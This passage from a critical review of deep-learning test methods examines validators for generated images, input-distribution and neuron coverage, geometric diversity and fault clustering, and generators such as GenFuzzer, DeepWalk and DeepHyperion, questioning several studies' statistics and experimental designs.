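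The new search found 5.6 times as many valid failing images as the baseline on the MNIST networks and 1.6 times as many on the house-number networks. For example, it found 29 on LeNet-1, compared with the baseline's one, and 83 on VGG-19, compared with 53. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes, and the NC of the valid tests was equal or higher on all eight networks.

The efficiency gain is convincing if one accepts the validator. The coverage gain is harder to interpret, because a suite of 29 images should cover more than a suite of one. Using the same VAE to guide the search and judge the result is also risky, because a VAE consists of neural networks and a gradient search can find images that exploit their weaknesses. The team did not check the new images with PixelCNN++ or with people, so some may have high scores without looking like digits.

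### Input distribution coverage

Even without invalid tests, the coverage score still measures neuron activity. Dola (2023), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, describes input distribution coverage, which uses features learned from the data instead of neurons.

A filter first rejects inputs unlike the training set. A VAE's encoder then turns each remaining input into a point with one coordinate per learned feature. Some coordinates match things a person can name, such as the slant of a digit, but others do not. Dola ignores coordinates that barely vary from image to image, since they carry almost no information.

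A second filter removes points that are unusually close to or far from the centre of the feature space. In a space with many dimensions, most of the probability lies in a shell around the centre, and Dola kept a shell containing 99.99% of it. The program divides each coordinate into intervals of equal probability and records which combinations of intervals occur together for every choice of t features:

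Coverage(T) = (number of t-way combinations that occur in T) / (number of feasible t-way combinations)

A combination is feasible if some point with those values lies in the shell. With six features, 20 intervals per feature and t = 3, there are 20 ways to choose three features and 8,000 combinations of intervals for each choice, or 160,000 in total before the program removes infeasible ones. A single image covers 20 of them, one for each choice of features. With a VAE of this size, the 10,000 MNIST test images covered 59.3% of the feasible combinations.

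Counting combinations matters because a suite may contain digits with thick strokes and digits that slant left, but none with both features. The coverage percentage also has a known maximum, although real data may never reach it. For one feature learned from Fashion-MNIST, the test images left nine of the 20 intervals empty, so any combination that includes one of those nine may be impossible to cover.

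Abbasishahkoo and colleagues believe that excluding invalid inputs makes the coverage calculation more accurate. It does keep meaningless images from counting towards coverage, provided the filter recognises them.

### Does it respond to new features?

To test the criterion, Dola used dSprites, an artificial dataset of 737,280 images. Each image shows a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background and is labeled with the figure's shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. Dola could therefore add images with a new feature value and compare the coverage gain with the gain from adding many more images whose values were already present.

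In one case, a suite with two of the six sizes had a median coverage of 60.6%. Adding about 12,000 images of a third size raised the median to 70.9%, while adding about 221,000 more images of the first two sizes raised it to 63.2%. Across three VAE designs, each trained ten times, the smaller but more varied addition raised coverage more in 585 of 750 comparisons.

The result held for shape, size and both positions, but not for rotation. Dola suggests this is because a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn, so many new rotations produce no new image. If so, it is correct that they added no coverage. This is some of the best evidence that a coverage score can depend more on what the inputs contain than on how many there are, though it comes from simple shapes with five known features.

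The other experiments are less informative. In one, Dola split the MNIST test images into left-leaning and right-leaning digits. Coverage fell from 59.3% for the full set to 36.3% and 32.8% for the two parts. Each part has less variety than the full set but also fewer images, and Dola did not compare the parts with random subsets of the same size.

Another experiment found rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of misclassified images. Dola built each suite by adding images to the previous one, so neither number could fall as the suites grew. This alone would produce a near-perfect rank correlation, even if coverage were unrelated to which images cause errors.

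A third experiment compared input distribution coverage with six neuron and surprise criteria. Dola filtered the output of several generators and added the remaining images, 1,000 at a time, to the full test sets of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Input distribution coverage rose by less than 1% in five of 25 cases, compared with 19 for SNAC and eight for distance-based surprise coverage. It was significantly more sensitive than NC, KMNC, NBC and likelihood-based surprise coverage, but not significantly more sensitive than SNAC or distance-based surprise coverage.

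Dola treats a larger rise in coverage as a sign of a better criterion. This assumes that the added images should raise coverage, but the generators made them by changing existing images, sometimes only by blurring them or altering their contrast. The dSprites experiment avoids this problem because it controls what is new in the added images.

### How validators compare with people

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) compared automatic validators with 220 human judges. They defined an image as valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the classifier's domain. They tested the 2021 VAE validator and SelfOracle, which also uses a VAE but needs no set of invalid images because its cut-off is set so that about 0.01% of ordinary data would fail.

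The images came from five generators, including DeepXplore and DLFuzz. The researchers started from a single class in each dataset, using the digit 5 for MNIST and the house-number dataset, and pizza for ImageNet. Each generator produced 100 images for each digit dataset and 20 for ImageNet. Two people judged each image, and the researchers dropped any image the two disagreed on. The table gives the combined results for all generators.

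| Validator and dataset | Rejected but valid to people | Rejected and invalid to people | Accepted but invalid to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 validator, MNIST | 138 | 0 | 19 |
| 2021 validator, SVHN | 78 | 40 | 30 |
| 2021 validator, ImageNet | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| SelfOracle, MNIST | 60 | 0 | 19 |
| SelfOracle, SVHN | 47 | 29 | 41 |
| SelfOracle, ImageNet | 0 | 0 | 6 |

On MNIST, the 2021 validator rejected 138 images that people could read and accepted all 19 that they couldn't. Riccio and Tonella attribute the wrongful rejections to DeepXplore and DLFuzz sometimes leaving the background slightly grey. People ignore this, but the VAE's training data contained only MNIST digits on completely black backgrounds. Of the 19 unreadable images, 18 came from DeepXplore, whose lighting rule sometimes turned the whole image nearly white or black. A VAE may rebuild such images easily because they contain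 so little detail.

Riccio and Tonella call the overall agreement of 78% a good match. That seems generous, because people considered most of the images valid. A validator that accepted every image would have agreed with people about 96% of the time on MNIST and 81% on SVHN. The 2021 validator agreed 67% and 70% of the time, and SelfOracle 83% and 76%. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, so their agreement was the same as this baseline.

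The newer study used the same VAE design and the same clothing images for MNIST as the 2021 study, so many of the "invalid" digits in the 2021 study were probably readable too. If so, the coverage they added would come from a disturbance that left the digits readable, not from meaningless images. That coverage would still be a poor sign of new content, but for the same reason as coverage from noisy copies.

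The stricter validator may be the better choice if a network will only ever read scans with clean black backgrounds, since an image with a grey background is then outside its intended use even if a person can read the digit. Riccio and Tonella define validity by whether an image is recognisable, while the VAE's score reflects whether it resembles the training data. A tester has to decide which of these matters before treating rejected images as worthless.

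Even a valid image may not reveal a real failure, because its correct label may differ from its seed's. On average, only 38% of the valid house-number images kept their seed's label. If the seed was a 5 and the classifier labels one of the other images a 1, the classifier may be right.

### Rare but legitimate inputs

The most useful tests are often legitimate inputs that the training data hardly cover. Dola cites a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect the white side of a lorry against a bright sky. A score based on resemblance to the training data will tend to be low for both such a scene and a meaningless image, so a single cut-off can easily reject both. Choosing the cut-off to separate digits from clothes does not solve this, because it doesn't show where unusual digits should fall.

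Validators reject some real data. The 2021 cut-off rejected about 0.3% of the MNIST test images (roughly 30) and 2.4% of the house numbers (roughly 620). The paper doesn't describe these images, so they may or may not be the unusual ones. Riccio and Tonella provide a clearer example with a generator that redraws house numbers in black and white. People agreed on 76 of its images and recognised 46 of those, but the 2021 validator rejected all 76. Neither study tested a collection of rare, real photographs, which would measure this problem most directly.

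On ImageNet, where images have richer content, the validators made the opposite error and accepted incoherent patchworks that people did not recognise as real objects. Riccio and Tonella attribute this to the variety of the training images, from which a VAE learns enough small visual features to rebuild almost anything. They suggest training validators on slightly noisy images and adding human judgements of meaning. The noise would help validators accept readable digits, but it would also make them accept more of the disturbances that inflate coverage.

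Dola also tried to generate rare inputs deliberately, with a program named CIT4DNN. The program builds a table in which each row assigns an interval to every learned feature, and every feasible combination of intervals for three features appears in at least one row. It picks a point from each row, uses a constraint solver to move the point into a chosen region if necessary, and decodes it into an image. The ordinary region held 99% of the probability. The rare region was an outer layer between the boundaries that enclose 99.99% and 99.9999% of the probability.

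This systematic choice helps most in regions that random sampling rarely reaches. In the ordinary region for MNIST, both methods covered every three-way combination, but random sampling needed about 99,000 images and CIT4DNN fewer than 15,000. In the rare region, random sampling reached only 88% coverage after trying 1.5 billion points in an hour, while CIT4DNN reached 100% in 74 seconds.

Dola then counted the images on which two networks disagreed. Driving networks disagreed if their steering angles had opposite signs and differed by a large amount. The same rule applied to heading for TaxiNet, which guides aircraft on a runway.

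| Dataset | Disagreements, ordinary region | Disagreements, rare region |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| House numbers | 18.6% | 24.6% |
| TaxiNet | 12.9% | 17.0% |
| Udacity driving images | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The networks' higher disagreement rate on rare MNIST digits fits the idea that rare inputs expose more failures, though the rate did not rise on the driving images. The networks might also disagree because some rare digits are illegible or ambiguous, which would make them invalid tests. Dola measured realism only in the ordinary region, and no human judges checked the rare images, so it is unclear how much each explanation accounts for the increase.

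## Measuring diversity without looking inside the network

Dola's learned-feature coverage needs a generative model trained on the same kind of data as the network, and a filter for invalid inputs. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried a simpler method in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, first posted in 2021. They measured how varied a set of images is without using the tested network or its training data, then checked whether more varied sets find more faults and reach more coverage. They did this partly because testers often can't see inside a network that another company supplies, and because running a large network on every candidate input takes time.

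### Three measures of variety

Each measure starts from a table V with one row per image and one column per feature. A row is the image's feature vector. Geometric diversity (GD) of a set S is

GD(S) = det(V × Vᵀ)

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped, and det is the determinant. The result equals the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are the feature vectors. For two vectors, it is the squared area of a parallelogram. The nearly parallel vectors (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.1) span an area of 0.1, so their GD is 0.01. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles, span an area of 1 and have a GD of 1, a hundred times as high.

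Adding an image multiplies GD by the squared distance between its vector and the closest weighted sum of the vectors already in the set. The score drops to zero if the new vector is a multiple of an existing one, such as (2, 0) beside (1, 0), or an exact duplicate, so the team deletes duplicates first. Any distance below 1 lowers the score. GD, like NLC, can therefore fall when tests are added, so it is only useful for comparing suites of the same size.

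The suite also can't contain more images than features, because the score would then always be zero. With 512 features, the full set of 10,000 MNIST test images would score zero. For larger suites, the team proposes taking features from an earlier layer that has enough of them. They use the logarithm of the determinant because the determinant itself can become too large for a computer to store.

Normalized compression distance (NCD) measures repetition by how well a file-compression program can shrink the set. If C(S) is the compressed length of the set, then

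NCD1(S) = (C(S) − smallest C(s) for any image s in S) / (largest C(S without s) for any image s in S)

and NCD(S) is the highest value of NCD1 for S or any of its subsets. Suppose two files each compress to 100 bytes. If they are identical, the pair compresses to little more than 100 bytes and the score is close to 0. If they have nothing in common, the pair takes about 200 bytes and the score is about 1.

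The third measure, STD, combines the standard deviations of the features:

STD(S) = √(sum over all features j of the variance of feature j in S)

The printed formula for STD leaves out the square in the variance. STD increases with distance from the average, which is not quite the same as variety. On a feature scaled from 0 to 1, a set with half its images at 0 and half at 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5, while a set spread evenly over the range has about 0.29. Two tight groups of near-copies can therefore score higher than a set in which every image is different.

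### Features from another network

The features come from VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 weight layers, trained on ImageNet. The team runs each image through it and records the activations just after the last convolutional layer. They then rescale each feature so its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1, which stops features with large values from dominating.

GD therefore measures activations, but those of VGG-16 rather than of the network being tested. The score stays the same when the developers retrain or replace the tested network, and a search can't raise it by exploiting that network's peculiarities. But GD can only detect differences that VGG-16 detects. VGG-16 learned from photographs, so it may capture differences between digits poorly, and the team's software has to enlarge the digit images and copy them into three colour channels first. If two medical scans differ in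 a detail that matters to a doctor but rarely appears in ordinary photographs, GD may score them as near-copies. If VGG-16 responds to grain or blur, GD will count these as variety.

### Adding classes to a set of fixed size

To check the three measures, the team drew 20 sets of 100 images, each from a single class. They then replaced some of the images with ones from a second class, then a third, until every set contained all ten classes in equal numbers. A set of 100 deer, for example, became 50 deer and 50 trucks. Because each set always had 100 images, any rise in its score had to come from which images it contained.

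GD rose at every step on all the datasets. STD mostly rose too, but dipped at seven classes on MNIST and between nine and ten on CIFAR-10. NCD did not rise consistently, and its averages stayed between 0.9895 and 0.9913. Scoring one set with NCD also took about an hour, so the team dropped it.

They suggest that the compression program may not have suited the image features. The formula may also be responsible. Suppose each image after the first adds half as much to the compressed length as it would take up alone. A set of 100 images this repetitive scores 49.5/50, or 0.99, which at this size is only 0.01 below the score for completely unrelated images.

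The check shows that GD responds to new classes, which is more than most coverage studies establish. But the test is fairly easy, since VGG-16 learned to tell kinds of objects apart. The team did not vary content within a class, such as an animal's pose, or compare the rise in GD from new classes with the rise from noise.

### Counting faults instead of errors

The team next examined whether diverse suites reveal more faults. Like Pei and colleagues, they did not want to judge a suite by its number of errors, since many errors can share a cause. A follow-up, *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023), illustrates this with two suites of equal size. The network gets 70% of the first suite wrong and 40% of the second, but the errors in the first are near-repeats, while those in the second lie far apart and probably have different causes.

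The team estimates faults by clustering the misclassified images from both the training and the test data. They extract 512 features from each image with VGG-16 and add its true and predicted classes. The UMAP algorithm compresses this list to fewer numbers, and HDBSCAN then groups images that lie in dense regions and sets aside the rest. Each group counts as one fault. The team tried more than 500 settings for each network and chose between them using two standard scores of cluster quality and a visual check.

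| Network and dataset | Accuracy | Errors on test images | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 87.85% | 1,215 | 85 |
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 84.5% | 1,542 | 137 |
| LeNet-4, Fashion-MNIST | 88% | 1,157 | 141 |
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 82.93% | 1,707 | 187 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 86% | 1,384 | 177 |
| LeNet-5, house numbers | 88% | 3,009 | 147 |

The accuracies are low, especially for MNIST, because the team deliberately undertrained some of the networks to leave room for improvement.

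To test whether a cluster has a single cause, they retrained the two CIFAR-10 networks with 85% of one cluster added to the training data, and repeated this for each of the ten largest clusters. The retrained ResNet-20 correctly classified 69% of the held-out images from the same cluster, but only 30% of the images from the remaining clusters. For the other network, the figures were about 65% and 28%. This shows that the clusters are more than random groupings, but it is weaker evidence of a shared cause, because training on some images usually helps with others that look similar and have the same label, whatever made the network fail.

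Other researchers use cruder counts. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) defines a fault type as a pair of true and predicted classes, such as a 7 classified as a 1, which gives 90 possible types for ten classes. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) counts only the distinct wrong labels. Neither count needs VGG-16, but both treat a faint 7 and a slanted 7 as the same fault if the network classifies both as 1. The clusters may sometimes separate such faults little better. The 85 clusters for LeNet-5 on MNIST are close in number to the 90 possible pairs, and the clustering program received both labels as input.

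### Which scores predict faults

For each network, the team drew 60 random suites from real data at each of five sizes (100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000 images). They calculated the rank correlation between each score and the number of faults the suite revealed. Six combinations of network and dataset, each with five suite sizes, gave 30 settings per measure.

GD had a significant positive correlation with faults in all 30 settings, and STD in ten. Across seven coverage criteria, 18 of 210 correlations were significant and positive: five for KMNC, four for TKNC, three for likelihood-based surprise coverage, two each for NC, NBC and SNAC, and none for distance-based surprise coverage. Chance alone would produce about five if coverage and faults were unrelated.

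GD clearly did better than coverage here, but it is still a weak predictor. In four of the six combinations, its correlations were between 0.25 and 0.39, so GD accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in how suites rank by faults. The correlations are also surprisingly uniform. With 60 suites per setting, chance alone should scatter them by about 0.12 on either side of the true value, but they vary by only about 0.04. A replication by another group on new suites would therefore be valuable.

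A more basic worry is that VGG-16 supplies the features for both GD and the fault clusters. Suites that are spread out in its feature space could reach more fault clusters simply because the clusters lie in the same space. The team tested this by clustering the whole test set, including correct predictions, and counting how many of these clusters each suite reached. That number had no significant positive correlation with faults in any of eight settings. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the check used only VGG-16 to extract features.

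The results for small suites are also hard to reconcile with the argument for counting faults. In preliminary experiments, the team found no significant correlation between the rate of wrong predictions and either diversity or coverage, and they suspected that repeated errors had hidden one. But a suite of 100 images contains few repeats. The random suites in *DeepGD* revealed about 11 faults on average for LeNet-5 on MNIST, compared with about 12 expected errors, and about 14 faults for the 12-layer network, compared with 17 expected errors. Repeated errors can make a large difference only in bigger suites, so if GD predicts the number of faults in suites of 100, it should predict the number of errors almost as well.

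### Whether diverse inputs raise coverage

The team used the same design to correlate GD with coverage directly, on equal-sized suites of real images. Such evidence is rare: Guo and colleagues list only one study in their survey that correlates coverage with measures of input diversity. The paper's text mentions 175 settings, but its appendix gives results for 210. Of these 210 correlations, 13 were significantly positive, three were significantly negative, and the rest were not significant. The averages in the table are calculated from the appendix.

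| Criterion | Significant positive correlations with GD, out of 30 | Average correlation with GD |
|---|---|---|
| KMNC | 6 | 0.19 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood-based | 1 | 0.09 |
| TKNC | 2 | 0.08 |
| NBC | 1 | 0.00 |
| SNAC | 2 | −0.01 |
| NC | 1 | −0.04 |
| Surprise coverage, distance-based | 0 | −0.05 |

The team concludes that diversity and coverage are generally not correlated. The averages for NC and the boundary criteria are consistent with this, but for KMNC, 25 of the 30 correlations were positive, and the highest was 0.66, for suites of 200 house-number images. KMNC seems to have a weak but real link with the variety of real images, which fits its better results against adversarial copies in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

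The test also had too little statistical power to support an unqualified claim of "no correlation". The published p-values are consistent with about 30 suites per setting rather than 60. With 30 suites, a correlation must reach about 0.36 to be significant, so the test would usually have missed one as strong as that between GD and faults.

Random suites don't differ much in diversity either, because each contains a similar mixture of the same ten classes. The experiment therefore shows that small differences in diversity barely affect most coverage scores, but not what happens when a tester adds a missing class. The sets that grew from one class to ten would have been ideal for testing this, but the team did not report their coverage. Pei and colleagues' results with pairs of digits suggest that neuron coverage would have risen with the number of classes.

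### Cost and use in choosing tests

On LeNet-5, GD was three to five times faster to compute than surprise coverage, including the time to extract the features, and only NC and TKNC were faster than GD. On ResNet-20, KMNC, NBC and SNAC took about 25 times as long as the other measures. Every measure took less than a minute for one suite of 400 images on LeNet-5, so the difference in speed matters mainly in a search that scores thousands of suites.

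*DeepGD* is such a search. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters 700 candidate suites over 300 generations, to find suites with both high GD and high uncertainty. It measures uncertainty with the Gini score, 1 − (sum of p² over all classes), where p is the probability the network gives to each class. The score is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes. The follow-up judged each suite by its fault detection rate:

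FDR = (faults revealed) / (suite size or total number of faults, whichever is smaller)

For suites of 100 images, the rate averaged over the six combinations was 12% for random selection, 13.5% for selection by NC at a threshold of 0.75, 42% for selection by Gini score alone, and 47% for *DeepGD*. Most of the improvement over random selection therefore comes from uncertainty. The five points that *DeepGD* adds come mainly from LeNet-1 on MNIST, where the rate rose from 28% to 42%. Another simple uncertainty score reached 41% there. On average, *DeepGD* beat the second-best method for each combination by about two points.

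Diversity seems to correct a weakness of uncertainty, which tends to pick similar images. Of the four methods compared, selection by Gini score produced the suites with the lowest GD in 11 of 18 cases. *DeepGD* took 200 to 850 seconds, while the simple scores took about five. The follow-up did not test selection by GD alone, which would have shown how well diversity works without the network's outputs. It also used the same fault clusters, and therefore relied on VGG-16 again.

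### The case against aiming for diversity

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing*, argue that testers should not pursue diversity in the first place. Ordinary programs have many complicated parts where unknown bugs may hide, so it makes sense to explore them widely. A classifier can go wrong in only one way that matters here, by giving the wrong label, so a tester can aim for that directly. One of their scores for an altered image x′ with true class i is

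max over all other classes j of (f_j(x′) − f_i(x′))

where f_j is the network's raw output for class j. The score rises as a wrong class catches up with the right one, and the network errs when it passes zero. On four datasets and three types of network, scores of this kind found errors better than diversity measures did, above all when the alterations were too small for a person to notice.

The measures they call diversity include neuron coverage and differences between activations, so their argument applies to the scores that GD was meant to replace. They also count wrong predictions, a measure that the fault-clustering work rejects. Their advice suits a developer who wants to know whether a network fails at all, but one who has to decide what to fix needs failures with different causes, and a score that only measures closeness to an error doesn't select for those. *DeepGD* is in effect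 a compromise, because it combines GD with a Gini score, which also targets errors.

### Whether noise can inflate geometric diversity

Neither the original study nor *DeepGD* measured GD on noisy copies, but the formula shows how noise could raise it. Suppose VGG-16 extracts features (1, 0) from an image and (1, 0.1) from a noisy copy. The pair has a GD of 0.01. If noise moves the copy's features twice as far, to (1, 0.2), GD rises to 0.04. At (1, 1), GD is 1, the same as for two unrelated images with perpendicular features (1, 0) and (0, 1). GD cannot distinguish a new object from noise that moves the features equally far.

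The effect grows quickly with the size of the suite. If noise moves each of 100 copies of one photograph in its own direction, doubling the movement multiplies GD by at least about 4⁹⁹, since every copy after the first contributes a factor of about four. Because the features come from a late layer of the VGG-16 classifier, faint noise may move them very little, and GD would then stay far below the score for 100 different photographs. Only an experiment can show how little they move. Kim and colleagues point out that noisy copies can look diverse to a network, and this may be true of VGG-16 too.

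Rescaling the features could make the problem much worse, depending on how the tester does it. The original paper seems to describe rescaling each feature to range from 0 to 1 within the set being scored. Two almost identical images with features (0.500, 0.501) and (0.501, 0.500) would then become (0, 1) and (1, 0), with a GD of 1. In a set containing only noisy copies of one photograph, this would remove nearly all information about how faint the noise was. The formulas in *DeepGD* suggest instead that the program scales the features once for the whole dataset, which avoids this problem.

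Researchers have used GD on both altered and generated images. According to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), Jiang and colleagues used it to measure the feature diversity of disturbed inputs. *DiffGAN* (2024) used it with VGG-16 features to compare two generators of test images, alongside a second measure based on the distribution of pixel values. Downing and colleagues applied it to the inputs that made their visual-implant networks produce unsafe stimulation. They averaged the score over five random subsets of 200 cases so that the number of cases would not affect it, and added a separate measure of how the violations varied across electrodes.

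Averaging over equal-sized subsets corrects for set size but not for noise. A direct test of the effect of noise would compare 100 different photographs with 100 noisy copies of ten of them, using the same fixed scaling for both sets and several strengths of noise. Repeating the test with a second feature extractor would show how much the result depends on VGG-16.

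## Changing an image's content instead of its pixels

Most of the generators described so far get new content only from their seeds. An image-generating model can add content that the seeds lack. It can turn a dog's head, make the dog lie down or replace it with a cat, and a fuzzer can then keep the images that raise coverage. But the model may also leave artifacts in the pixels or change the correct label without anyone noticing.

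### Replacing the object in a photograph

Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas (2023), in *Semantic Data Augmentation for Deep Learning Testing using Generative AI*, introduced GenFuzzer, which adds Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, to the usual fuzzing loop. GenFuzzer picks a seed image at random and uses a segmentation network to find the outline of its main object. It then replaces the object's name in the image's caption with the name of another class, so a caption about a dog in the back seat of a car becomes a prompt for a panda in the same seat. Stable Diffusion repaints the outlined area to match the prompt. GenFuzzer repeats this for each remaining class.

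GenFuzzer then checks each variant's quality, for which it offers three measures. The structural similarity index (SSIM) and FID both compare the variant with the seed, with SSIM comparing brightness, contrast and structure. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, scores how well the variant fits the prompt. Finally, GenFuzzer keeps the variants that raise the test set's coverage.

CLIP is the closest GenFuzzer comes to a label check. The program deliberately replaces the object, so the correct label is the class named in the prompt, but no one confirmed that the new object was recognisable. SSIM partly conflicts with replacing the object, because a panda painted over a dog will usually look less like the seed than another dog would.

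The team tested VGG-19 on photographs of ten kinds of animal from COCO, LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10, and an 18-layer network on pictures of leaves. The quality measures often gave different results. For COCO, 92% of the variants passed FID, 58% passed CLIP and 49% passed SSIM. For CIFAR-10, 8% passed FID and 29% passed SSIM. The only baseline was the same fuzzer with Gaussian noise in place of Stable Diffusion. The table gives average coverage over ten runs.

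| Network and inputs | NC | KMNC | NBC | Surprise coverage, likelihood-based | Importance-driven coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, initial test set | 5.9% | 2.6% | 13.7% | 22.2% | 40.3% |
| VGG-19, repainted | 13.2% | 16.7% | 31.8% | 38.9% | 43.8% |
| VGG-19, noise | 4.9% | 14.6% | 13.3% | 18.1% | 29.0% |
| LeNet-5, initial test set | 54.9% | 13.8% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 21.1% |
| LeNet-5, repainted | 67.2% | 21.2% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 45.1% |
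| LeNet-5, noise | 47.0% | 14.3% | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| Leaf network, initial test set | 25.4% | 19.6% | 11.7% | 49.6% | 42.9% |
| Leaf network, repainted | 32.9% | 35.2% | 42.6% | 69.2% | 68.8% |
| Leaf network, noise | 8.3% | 19.9% | 21.7% | 35.8% | 37.5% |

Missaoui and colleagues describe these as scores after adding the new images to the test set, but that can't be right. Adding tests never lowers NC or NBC, yet NC is below its initial value in all three noise rows, and NBC is below its initial value for LeNet-5 even with repainted images. The scores are probably for the generated images alone. If so, the differences from the initial test set are not coverage gains, and the comparison between repainting and noise depends on how many images each method generated.

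The paper doesn't give the number of images in the coverage experiment. In the quality experiment, CLIP accepted 1,596 repainted and 450 noisy images for COCO, 1,232 and 277 for the leaves, and 226 and 7 for CIFAR-10. If the coverage experiment used similar numbers, the larger number of repainted images could explain much of the advantage of repainting.

The team used ten slices for KMNC, so a single image whose activations all lie in the training range should score 10% by itself. The whole COCO test set scored only 2.6%, which suggests that the program didn't compute the standard formula.

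It is also unclear whether the validity check was equally strict for both methods. The team reports CLIP results for both, but FID and SSIM only for repainted images. They also don't state which text CLIP compared with each noisy image. This matters because a noisy image of a dog could match its own caption well but not a prompt for a panda.

GenFuzzer did not count wrong predictions, and it measured semantic diversity by the rise in coverage, which assumes the link between the two that the experiment needed to show. The paper demonstrates that one can build a fuzzer that changes an image's content, but its results don't establish that new content raises coverage more than noise does.

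### Moving along a learned manifold

DeepWalk, described in *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021), changes an image's content but keeps its class. It is based on the idea that realistic images of one class lie on a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels. In the paper's example of Border Collie photographs, moving along one dimension roughly changes which way the dog faces, and moving along another makes it stand or lie down.

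DeepWalk's manifolds come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator turns 120 coordinates and a class label into a picture. To start from a real photograph, DeepWalk searches for the coordinates whose picture most resembles it, then creates a new input by moving to another position on the manifold within the same class. It keeps the input if the picture raises coverage and the generator is no more sensitive to small movements there than at the most sensitive seed. The sensitivity condition removed less than 1% of the inputs.

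The word "provably" in the title needs care. The proof concerns generators that place K separate classes in one continuous space. If α is the share of generated images that lie on a manifold and β is the share of the manifolds that they cover, then

α ≤ exp(−(D / 2L) × √(2 × log(K × β)))

where D is the smallest distance between two classes and L limits how fast the generator's output can change. With D/2L = 1 and β = 1, the ceiling is 12% for ten classes and 2.4% for a thousand. For a single class, it is 100%, which allows every image to be valid but doesn't guarantee that any are. The proof therefore exposes a weakness in rival generators. It does not show that DeepWalk's dogs still look like dogs.

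Yuan and colleagues tested five network designs on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They compared DeepWalk with *DeepHunter*, *TensorFuzz* and two other tools that alter existing images. All five tools had the same seeds and the same running time, four hours for CIFAR-10 and six for ImageNet, but could produce different numbers of tests.

DeepWalk reached the highest neuron coverage (NC) on all ten networks and was the only tool to raise neuron boundary coverage (NBC) or strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC). DeepHunter reached a higher k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) than DeepWalk on three networks. The team attributes this to DeepHunter making many small changes around each seed, which fill nearby slices of each neuron's activation range.

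The team excluded images with pixel values outside 0 to 255, which made up 77% of *DeepHunter*'s output on ImageNet. They removed these images after the runs, so the tool had already used time generating them. On ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, guided by NLC, the exclusion cut *DeepHunter*'s wrong predictions from 18,371 to 7,446, while DeepWalk had 21,675. The exclusion therefore accounts for more than three quarters of the final gap. The team acknowledges that a tester can fix the problem by cutting pixel values off at 0 and 255. If *DeepHunter* had done this during the runs, many of the excluded images might have remained useful tests.

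The most informative result comes from a version of DeepWalk that took random steps. The full program instead chooses its next direction by learning from the steps that raised coverage. The table compares both versions with *DeepHunter* on ResNet-50. The counts of wrong predictions come from runs guided by NC.

| Measure and dataset | DeepHunter | Random steps on the manifold | Full DeepWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
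| NC, CIFAR-10 | 60.6% | 60.9% | 64.4% |
| NC, ImageNet | 62.5% | 62.5% | 66.9% |
| SNAC, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% | 3.3% |
| SNAC, ImageNet | 0% | 0% | 2.6% |
| Wrong predictions, CIFAR-10 | 2,011 | 2,265 | 4,073 |
| Wrong predictions, ImageNet | 7,455 | 7,337 | 19,679 |

Random changes to content did about as well as changes to pixels, so DeepWalk's advantage here comes from the steering. The steering may have found poses that the network handles badly. It may also have moved the coordinates to places where the GAN generates poor images, which would produce unusual activations too. The team did not check which of these raised SNAC.

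The researchers considered it impractical to check so many images' labels by hand, so they used the Inception Score and FID instead. DeepWalk's images had a lower (better) FID than *DeepHunter*'s, 54 against 70. FID compares whole collections, so it can't show whether an individual image of a dog still shows a dog, and it favors a generator trained to imitate the same collection.

Retraining gives better, though indirect, evidence. Adding 7,000 of DeepWalk's failing images to the training data raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.2% to 80.8%, while *DeepHunter*'s 7,455 images raised it to 78.9%. An improvement as large as DeepWalk's would be unlikely if most of its labels were wrong.

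### Filling a map of readable features

Yuan and colleagues suggest that future criteria should count the visible properties a test suite covers instead of the states of neurons. Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) built a test generator, *DeepHyperion*, on a similar principle. It places inputs on a map whose axes measure features a person can name, such as the thickness and slant of a digit. The search picks a filled cell at random, alters its input slightly and finds the cell where the result belongs. If that cell is empty, the input counts as new. If it is occupied, the new input replaces the old one only if it is closer to causing a failure, or fails more clearly.

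DeepHyperion alters a description of the input instead of its pixels. It represents a digit as a set of curves and moves the points that control them. It represents a road as a line through a series of points, and the line must stay inside a fixed area and not cross itself.

To choose the features for digits, three of the researchers rated 630 images and compared their ratings with automatic measurements. They measured thickness, which they call boldness, by counting bright pixels, and the count had a correlation of 0.67 with their ratings. The correlation was 0.90 for gaps in the stroke and 0.43 for slant. They dropped smoothness because its correlation was only 0.05. For roads, they chose the number of turns, the tightest curve and the range of directions.

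On such a map, faint noise usually leaves an image in the same cell, so the image doesn't count as new. Strong noise that brightens the background could register as boldness, but DeepHyperion can't add such noise because it draws every image from curves. The map also misses any variation its axes don't measure. A 5 with an unusual loop doesn't count as new if the map already has a 5 with the same boldness and slant.

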